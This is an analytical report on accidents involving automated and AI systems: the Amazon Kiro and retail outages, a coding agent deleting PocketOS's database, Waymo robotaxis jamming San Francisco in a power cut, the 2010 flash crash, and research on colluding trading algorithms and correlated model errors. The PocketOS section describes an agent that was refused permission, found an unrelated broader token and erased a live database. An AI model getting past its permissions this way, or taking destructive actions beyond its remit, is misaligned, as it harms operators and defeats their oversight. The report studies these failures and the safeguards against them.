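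Amazon's statements do not establish whether a person approved the deletion. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and The Stack quotes an AWS spokesperson saying that users have to configure which actions it may take. Either somebody approved the deletion when Kiro asked, in which case a person made the final decision on bad advice and "user error" fits rather well, or somebody had turned off the requests and Kiro acted unsupervised. A senior AWS employee told Rosner-Uddin that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro acted unsupervised. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem (an analysis of what went wrong) but did not release it. According to The Stack, AWS publishes a full post-mortem only about once a year.

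Amazon and the Financial Times also disagreed about a second incident. Three employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon first said that this had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". It later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So there seems to have been a second incident, but too little is known about it to apply the same test.

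After the December interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. These measures are quite consistent with the claim of user error, since a company that blames loose access controls would be expected to tighten them, though The Decoder saw a tension between the two. Removing excess permissions is a better remedy than trying to make the agent choose well every time, because it also limits the damage from human mistakes.

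### The retail incidents of March 2026

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping website, which a different part of the company runs, had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. Internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised describe two of them in some detail. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon Q was one of the triggers. On 5 March shoppers could not check out or see prices for nearly six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Someone had released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

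Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March to discuss the outages. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quoted a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The note also listed, as a contributing factor, new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg credits the Financial Times with this detail, while Nolan credits CNBC. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or someone may have checked the draft and found the reference was wrong. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

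Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the sentence about the wiki. If the tool had given correct advice, the engineer would presumably not have made the error. Amazon could argue that the engineer might have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake without AI, though a careful reader might have noticed that the page was old. The error therefore probably would not have happened without the AI tool, but this is less clear than in the Kiro case, where the tool both made the plan and carried it out.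 By Amazon's own account, stronger safeguards would certainly have reduced the damage.

The documents suggest that the AI-related incident was the one on 2 March. If so, the outage of 5 March lost more than 50 times as many orders with no AI involved. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from the Business Insider report, notes that some failures happened where a rule requiring two people to authorise changes was missing or bypassed. It also mentions updates that spread widely because safeguards were lacking, and corrupted data that took hours to repair. These are old problems in software. AI can make them more frequent by letting engineers release more changes, but the March losses are mainly evidence of weaknesses in approving changes and containing failures.

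### The new controls and the people who apply them

Treadwell announced a 90-day reset for about 335 of the systems that most directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it in an approval tool, and pass automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. He called this "controlled friction". The added steps deliberately restore some of the slack that kept air traffic control safe. He also promised lasting safeguards, some using AI agents and others using fixed rules that always give the same result for the same input.

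The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about whether the company also made a rule specifically about AI. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. In its correction, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, in Canadian Occupational Safety, reports both the denial and the reset. The two are compatible because the reported reset covers critical changes whether or not engineers used AI to write them. That seems the better design, given what happened on 5 March.

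A second reviewer helps only if they have time to check the code, and Quinn points out that Amazon has been laying off the people peer review needs. According to Roytburg, the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Some engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", which is automation bias in the step meant to catch the tool's errors.

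Amazon has since changed at least some of these incentives. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company's guidelines for software engineers emphasised results for customers over how much AI the engineers used.

### An agent that found its own permission

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a database deleted in April 2026. The case is useful because the cloud provider published its own account. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, also described the events in a long post, which gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells.

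A coding agent was working on a test version of the software when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which it did not have permission to do. It searched for a token (a string of characters that works like a password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion. With one command, the agent erased the company's live database and the backups stored with it. *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, published by Computing, reported a 30-hour outage.

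Both necessary causes from December appear again. The database would have survived if the agent had stopped and reported the mismatch, or if the token had covered only web addresses. But this agent behaved worse than the one Rosner-Uddin's sources described at AWS, because it met a refusal and worked around it. A narrow role therefore offers less protection than it seems to when the agent can read files containing broader credentials.

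Railway, the cloud provider, focused on making deletion reversible. Its post-mortem, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, quotes the command that the agent sent. According to daily.dev's summary, Railway already waited 48 hours before completing deletions that customers requested through its website, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. It now applies the delay to both. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that Railway also recovered the lost data. The delay is an attractive safeguard because it works even when the agent chooses badly, the permission is too broad and nobody reviews the command. However, it does not prevent the interruption, and it cannot help where an action has immediate physical effects.

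In December 2026 Amazon introduced its own product for this problem, AWS Greenlight, which is meant to keep agents within set limits, as Albertson (2026) reported in *Agents at the center*. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," whereas the agent at PocketOS had picked its permissions as well as its plan.

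## Robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis, or robotaxis, stopped and waited for a person to approve their next move. The coding agent at PocketOS, by contrast, did its damage by working around a refusal. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and was running more than 2,500 cars in several US cities at the time. Its cars blocked an ambulance, fire crews and buses, although Waymo says they mostly did what their designers intended.

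### How a car gets help from a person

A Waymo car drives itself, but when its software cannot confidently resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person in an office that may be thousands of miles away. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants answer specific questions, and the software can use or reject their answers. They do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

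This ratio works only if few cars need help at the same moment. Outsiders cannot easily check how often cars need help. US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from an assistant before crossing, and waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the power cut.

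### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Most of what is known about the timing comes from two later filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one. SFMTA submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

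Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above usual. The assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

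City records suggest the trouble began earlier and lasted longer. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. Emergency dispatchers began phoning Waymo's hotline for first responders at about 3 pm. Between 2 pm and midnight, the city received reports of 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. A suspension stops new rides, but cars already on the street still have to park or return to a depot, often through the same dark intersections.

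### What the count of 1,593 stops measures

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which Waymo said happened 62 times, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

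The count may overstate the problem. Waymo points out that it can include cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and that confirming a car needed help requires reviewing each stop. But the count also doesn't distinguish the worst cases, because a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each add one to the total. Even a car that drove on by itself may have blocked a lane for a long time first. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary (SFCTA (2026)). It had at first withheld even the totals as trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported, and released them three weeks later.

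The 829 robotaxis in the area made more than 1,500 stops, an average of nearly two each. KQED and SFCTA both mistakenly wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

Waymo prefers to cite the more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars successfully crossed that day. If all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been about one for every four crossings, but some stops had other causes, so the true rate was lower. The two figures are compatible because a car that waited ten minutes at a dark signal and then crossed safely would presumably count in both. The crossings are therefore good evidence that the software could get a car across a dark intersection, but not that the cars kept traffic moving.

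### How a cautious rule overloads the people behind it

The rule is sensible for a single car, which loses almost no time if it gets confirmation within seconds and is less likely to drive into cross traffic. But this works only if an assistant is free. On an ordinary day, cars run into difficulties at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. During a power cut, hundreds of cars need confirmation within the same few hours.

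The jam counts as an emergent failure because the cars together sent more requests for help than the assistants could handle, even though the rule was reasonable for each car and the assistants may have worked as fast as they normally do. It also resembles a common-mode failure, since all the cars ran the same software and one event triggered the same behaviour in many of them.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose ten assistants each need two minutes per request, so together they can answer 300 an hour. On a normal evening the cars send 200 requests an hour and get quick replies, but during a power cut they send 400.

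- After one hour, 100 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue now must wait for 100 answers, which takes 20 minutes.
- After two hours, 200 cars are waiting, and a new arrival waits 40 minutes.
- If requests then drop back to 200 an hour, the assistants clear the backlog by only 100 cars an hour, so the queue lasts for another two hours.

If cars send *a* requests an hour and the staff can answer only *c*, the backlog after *t* hours is (*a* − *c*) × *t* requests. Dividing the backlog by *c* gives the wait in hours for a new request. In this example, demand exceeds capacity by only a third, yet the wait grows from almost nothing to 40 minutes. With 250 requests an hour the backlog would not grow, so a company whose system coped with many small power cuts could have learned little about how it would handle a large one. Waymo said that its confirmation rule had been effective in smaller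 outages.

The slow recovery in the example may also help to explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

The calculation so far leaves out the effect of waiting cars on other traffic. A car standing in a traffic lane holds up the vehicles behind it, and some of those are robotaxis that may then need help too. If each waiting car causes one extra request every two hours, the backlog after two hours is about 340 cars instead of 200, and the wait is nearly 70 minutes. The growth eventually slows because the fleet is limited and a car that is already waiting does not join the queue again, but by then much of the fleet is standing still.

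In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that images from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. He points out that the order in which assistants answer the cars' requests then matters, because helping a blocked car achieves nothing until the car in its way moves. A company that treats each car as independent may find it hard to choose the right order, and Smith thinks that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

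Smith offered this as one of three possible explanations. The other two were that the cars had lost their wireless connections or had rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's account of a backlog supports the first explanation. However, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so lost connections may have made things worse.

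Politicians have paid more attention to where the assistants work. About half are in the Philippines, and both Markey's office and a San Francisco supervisor objected to this. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad and 150 for those in the United States. The extra 100 milliseconds could matter when a car faces a sudden hazard, but it makes little difference when the car has already waited several minutes for an assistant to become free.

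### Ambulances, fire crews and buses

In the most serious incident in the city's filing, an ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 pm to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 pm to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 pm, firefighters were on their way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later. In seven of the 42 reported incidents, Waymo cars blocked city buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes.

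Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline in all, which took more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to first responders. The hotline was supposed to be the fallback when a car got stuck, but the same surge overloaded both the hotline and the help for the cars at the same time.

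The city admits that its evidence is patchy. Staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork, so many incidents probably went unrecorded. It is also hard to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut. The city counted at least four incidents in which emergency crews had to move robotaxis themselves, while Waymo knew of two. The filing does not link any death or injury to the delays.

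The power cut affected San Francisco's ambulances even though they do not depend on Waymo's software. The substation failure knocked out traffic signals, which caused robotaxis to stop in streets that ambulances also use. Checking whether the ambulance service depends on AI would not have revealed this danger. Neither would Waymo's crash record, which leaves out cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything.

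### Software, staffing and emergency plans

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems began.

The illustrative queue supports most of this diagnosis, since stopping the extra requests after half an hour would leave 50 cars waiting rather than 200. Still, the confirmation rule was part of the software, and the staff might have kept up if the cars had sent fewer requests. It seems fairer to say that management failed to revisit a cautious rule as the fleet grew. The number of rides had more than tripled in a year, and Waymo more or less conceded the point when it said it was now refining the rule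 "to match our current scale".

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings and Koopman both want companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. Fleet size matters because cars queue for remote help, so a procedure that is safe for 100 cars may fail with 1,000. Koopman is especially worried about an earthquake, in which thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

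Smith argues that companies and public officials should plan together for lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, blocked roads, and a time when many people depend on automated vehicles. San Francisco could suspend its robotaxi service that evening because human drivers were still available. One resident told Fortune that his train station had closed because of the power cut, so he called an Uber, whose driver had to swerve between five Waymo cars to pick him up. If most human drivers left the trade, a suspension would strand far more people.

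Smith also sees a gap in the technical standard that defines levels of driving automation. At level 4, a car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help when it cannot finish a trip. Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. If a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, a lower level. Classifying it there would make it harder for companies to treat every stop as safe.

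There had been some warning of the problem. City officials had reported dozens of stalled robotaxis blocking traffic before the state approved commercial service in 2023. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans and studies of how well transport systems would withstand disruption. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

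### Waymo's defence and its changes

Waymo attributes most of the congestion to the power cut itself, which was severe enough that the city advised residents to stay at home. The company told the CPUC that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals correctly and that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address. At the hearing in March, its representatives were more apologetic and accepted full responsibility for "communication gaps".

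Waymo has made two main technical changes. Its staff now receive an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. They can also mark a whole region as having no power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first, but did not say how many people it had added.

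Marking a region is a good remedy for this overload because one decision replaces hundreds of answers to the same question. The drawback is that cars will cross more dark intersections without a human check. That loss may be small, since the checks are fallible too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A more serious limitation is that the change applies only to power cuts, so an event that confuses many cars in some other way could fill the queue again.

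### The response of regulators

California's two robotaxi regulators, the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), both said in December 2025 that they were looking into the event. Neither seems to have published findings on what caused the stoppages. San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises to test them, and public data on where and how long cars stop. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers matters such as exemptions, airports and the reinstatement of permits, but does not address these requests.

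California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised cars, and let the DMV limit the size of a fleet. They are only partly a response to the power cut, since some carry out a law passed in 2024.

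Answering within 30 seconds would have spared the dispatchers a lot of waiting, but it does not ensure that anyone can move the car. An order to leave a zone also does not ensure that cars stay out. On 20 December the city sent two messages asking companies to keep their cars away from the fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car was blocking the street six minutes after the second. The power to limit fleet size deals more directly with overload. The DMV did restrict Waymo in November 2026 by barring it from freeways, but it did so because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

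### Similar events in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some cars stalled on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, Fortune, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions but no injuries, and says that the suspected failure triggered safety stops. This looks more like a common-mode failure than an overloaded queue, but Baidu's cars had the same basic problem as Waymo's, because stopping may be the safest response when one car cannot proceed normally but is unsafe when 100 cars do it on busy roads.

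On 4 July, holiday crowds brought San Francisco traffic to a standstill. Waymo's electric cars idled until their batteries ran out, then blocked the streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The feedback was much like that in December, since the jam drained the batteries and the dead cars prolonged the jam. Waymo's earlier changes for dark traffic signals could not help.

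In mid-November 2026, several Waymo cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused service during the storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, it stopped all service in the city at 4 am on Monday, before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This was the early suspension Koopman had called for, and it was possible because forecasters had predicted the storms. An earthquake would come without that warning, while cars were already on the road.

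## Trading programs that react to one another and banks that share models

The robotaxis in San Francisco jammed because they all requested help from the same small staff. In financial markets, programs trade directly with one another, and a price can collapse before anyone can respond. The best-documented example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which investigators could reconstruct the programs' actions almost second by second. Those programs followed simple rules and were not AI in today's sense.

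### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, since the seller gains if the index falls. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). According to their summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), share indices had already fallen more than 4% on 6 May before the crash began.

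At 2:32 pm an investor began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge a large portfolio. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The investor could instead have arranged one block sale or managed the trade personally.

This rule is reasonable in an ordinary market, because high volume usually means that many people want to buy, so a large seller can trade without moving the price much. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, and the same contract can change hands many times without reaching a buyer who wants to keep it.

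High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, avoid holding large positions for long. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, these firms, the original seller and other traders pushed the E-mini down about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, then bought the cheap futures and sold shares. This spread the fall to the stock market, where a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 also lost 3%.

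The high-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The sell program's rule counted these trades like any others. At 9% of volume, they alone would have allowed the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts, about twelve times as many as the high-frequency traders had absorbed.

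By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, according to official findings quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, later testified that sales of just 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5 points.

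At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, new buyers came in and the price rose by more than 40 points. The sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, less than half of its order.

Trouble continued in individual shares after the pause, in what the investigators described as a second crisis. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move. As with the stopped robotaxis, each firm was taking a precaution, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers for several more minutes.

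CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. But the program's rule fixed its share at 9%, so the share would have stayed small however much harm the program did. A better measure is the number of contracts it sold relative to the number wanted by buyers who intended to hold them, and by 2:45 pm there were hardly any such buyers.

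In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of manipulating the E-mini market on the day of the crash with orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, though researchers dispute how much he contributed to the crash. Even so, the feedback between the sell program and the rapid resale was an emergent failure, because the programs involved did roughly what their owners had designed them to do.

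### Programs that learn to trade

The seller's rule in 2010 was simple enough to state in one sentence, so a careful colleague could have asked what would happen if volume rose while buyers left. A program that uses reinforcement learning has no such simple rule to check. It tries different actions, receives a reward such as profit, and gradually favours the actions that have earned the most reward. If other programs in the market are learning too, what it learns also depends on them.

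Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market. They started from the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which speculators have private information about an asset's value. A speculator who buys a lot pushes up the price and so reveals the information to everyone else. Trading cautiously keeps the information valuable for longer. When several speculators have the same information, though, each is tempted to trade more than the others, and this competition shrinks their profits. They would all earn more if they all traded less, at the expense of the people they trade with.

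The researchers then replaced these speculators with learning programs. Dou and colleagues describe the problem that each program *i* has to solve with this equation:

*V*ᵢ(*s*) = max over *x* of { E[*u*ᵢ | *s*, *x*] + *ρ* E[*V*ᵢ(*s*′) | *s*, *x*] }

Here *s* is the current state of the market, *x* is the order the program places, *u*ᵢ is its immediate profit and *s*′ is the state that follows. E is the average over possible outcomes, and *ρ* is the weight the program gives to the future. The value of a state is the best available sum of immediate profit and discounted later profit. The program isn't given these averages and estimates them by trial and error. Because later profits count, it can learn to avoid an order that raises profit today but makes the other programs trade more aggressively tomorrow.

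The programs learned to hold back "without agreement, communication, or intent", and they earned more than they could have under competition. Prices also became less efficient, meaning they reflected less of what the speculators knew.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens. The first is a price-trigger strategy. The programs trade cautiously while the price stays within a normal range, but a large move suggests that one of them has traded aggressively for extra profit. The others then trade aggressively for a while, which removes the gain from doing so. The second is a shared error in learning. If a program places a large order and loses money through bad luck, it estimates that large orders earn little and rarely tries them again, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. If all the programs learn in this way, they all trade too cautiously, which happens to be profitable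 for them.

The shared error seems the more relevant of the two to accident risk. It requires only that firms use similar learning methods, even if the programs are unsophisticated and don't monitor one another. Testing one program alone would probably miss the error, because holding back looks like ordinary caution until every program does it.

Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, points out that the programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and play an endlessly repeated game. The results describe their behaviour after learning has settled. In a real market, competitors arrive, rules change and news breaks, so learning may never settle. Real firms also impose risk limits. The simulation therefore shows that trading programs can learn to collude, but not that they are doing so in any actual market. The harm it describes is a steady cost to other investors,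 not a crash.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". Brown counts 322 uses of forms of the word in the Wharton paper, even though its abstract denies that there was any agreement or intent. Brown is right that the word ordinarily implies these, but the people trading against the programs lose the same amount of money whatever the behaviour is called. The choice of word matters mainly for enforcement, because cartel cases usually depend on evidence of an agreement, and investigators would find none here.

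The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a more dangerous possibility, in which trading models learn that they make more profit when markets are under stress and then act to make stress more likely, without their managers knowing. The Bank cites no case of this happening.

### Many banks, few models

Programs can also have a common-mode failure without reacting to one another. In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm or very similar ones. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this mathematically, using the example of employers who choose from the same applicants.

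If two employers each rely on their own imperfect judgement, one may hire a good applicant whom the other overlooked, but if both use the same ranking program, they overlook the same people. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two employers can each have good reason to adopt a shared program that is more accurate than their own judgement, and still end up with worse hires overall. So a regulator can't conclude that a market is better off just because every firm has chosen a more accurate tool.

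Lending carries a similar risk when banks share models. If two banks use the same credit model and it wrongly rejects a small business, both will turn it down. If the model wrongly approves a whole class of loans, both banks lose money at the same time. The Bank of England warns that an unnoticed error in a widely used open-source component or data library could make many lenders misjudge the same risk, and compares this to the collective mispricing that fed the debt bubble before the 2008 financial crisis.

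Banks could buy models from different suppliers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred language models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict.

Models with the same developer or the same basic design had more errors in common. Many of the models that Kim and colleagues took from Hugging Face are modified versions of a few families such as Llama and Qwen, so a buyer could choose two models with different names that come from the same family. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

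Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some of the questions that good models get wrong have faulty answer keys, and two models whose answers differ from a faulty key are not making a mistake. The models are also old now, and answering exam questions is very different from judging loans. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a bank using two suppliers gets two independent assessments.

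### How much a shared cause matters

Even a small overlap in causes can remove most of the benefit of having two systems. Engineers estimate the effect with what they call the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two systems fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of those failures has a cause that brings down both systems together. Then the probability that both fail is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

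The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If each system has a probability *p* = 0.001 of failing on a given day, two independent systems would fail together about once in a million days. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is only 0.00000081. The total is about 0.0001, a hundred times the probability if the systems were independent. The bank would then have a double failure about once every 27 years, instead of the once in about 2,700 years it expected.

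| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both systems fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 1 time |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 11 times |
| 10% | 0.0001 | about 100 times |
| All | 0.001 | 1,000 times |

Adding a third system with the same weakness hardly helps. Shared causes would still bring down all three on one day in 10,000, whereas three independent systems would fail together on one day in a billion. Making each system more reliable also helps less than it would if failures were independent. If a bank halves *p* but leaves *β* at 10%, the chance of a double failure falls by half instead of three-quarters. Once shared causes account for most of the risk of joint failure, money is usually better spent on finding and removing them than on buying another backup.

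Nobody knows *β* for AI models in banking. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to test questions, which can't be used as an estimate of *β* because it measures failures of two working systems from one cause. A bank could learn something about *β* by running two candidate models on the same past cases and counting the serious errors they share. But past cases contain few examples of the unusual conditions in which shared errors would do the most damage.

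### What central banks have found so far

In April 2025, the Bank of England was concerned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions in markets and then all sell during a shock. This could happen even if each firm managed its own risks well, because firms have little reason to consider how their sales affect others. The Bank was also concerned about shared errors in lending and about reliance on a few AI suppliers, whose outages could interrupt services such as payments.

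But it also found that autonomous AI trading did not seem to be widespread. Trading firms had used established machine learning methods for years to predict prices, mostly with a person involved. In many markets they lacked enough good data to train a model to trade on its own, and such a model might behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in its training data. In the Bank's 2024 survey, firms described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous, but about half said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

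In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Hall had taken the subject seriously enough to devote a speech to it the year before, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024).

The Bank's tone has since become more urgent. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly". Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's November warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease of buying or selling without moving the price.

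Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also said that common technologies and suppliers were tying financial firms more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee still considers the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions.

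Business Quarter also describes a danger outside trading. If many customers let agents manage their savings, the agents could each do what their owners wanted and still move deposits out of a bank much faster than people would, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to respond.

Business Quarter reports results from the newest survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, from October 2026. Of the firms answering the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. 22% reported agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% reported broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 figure, which was a share of uses. They also don't separate agents that trade bonds from agents that sort customers' emails.

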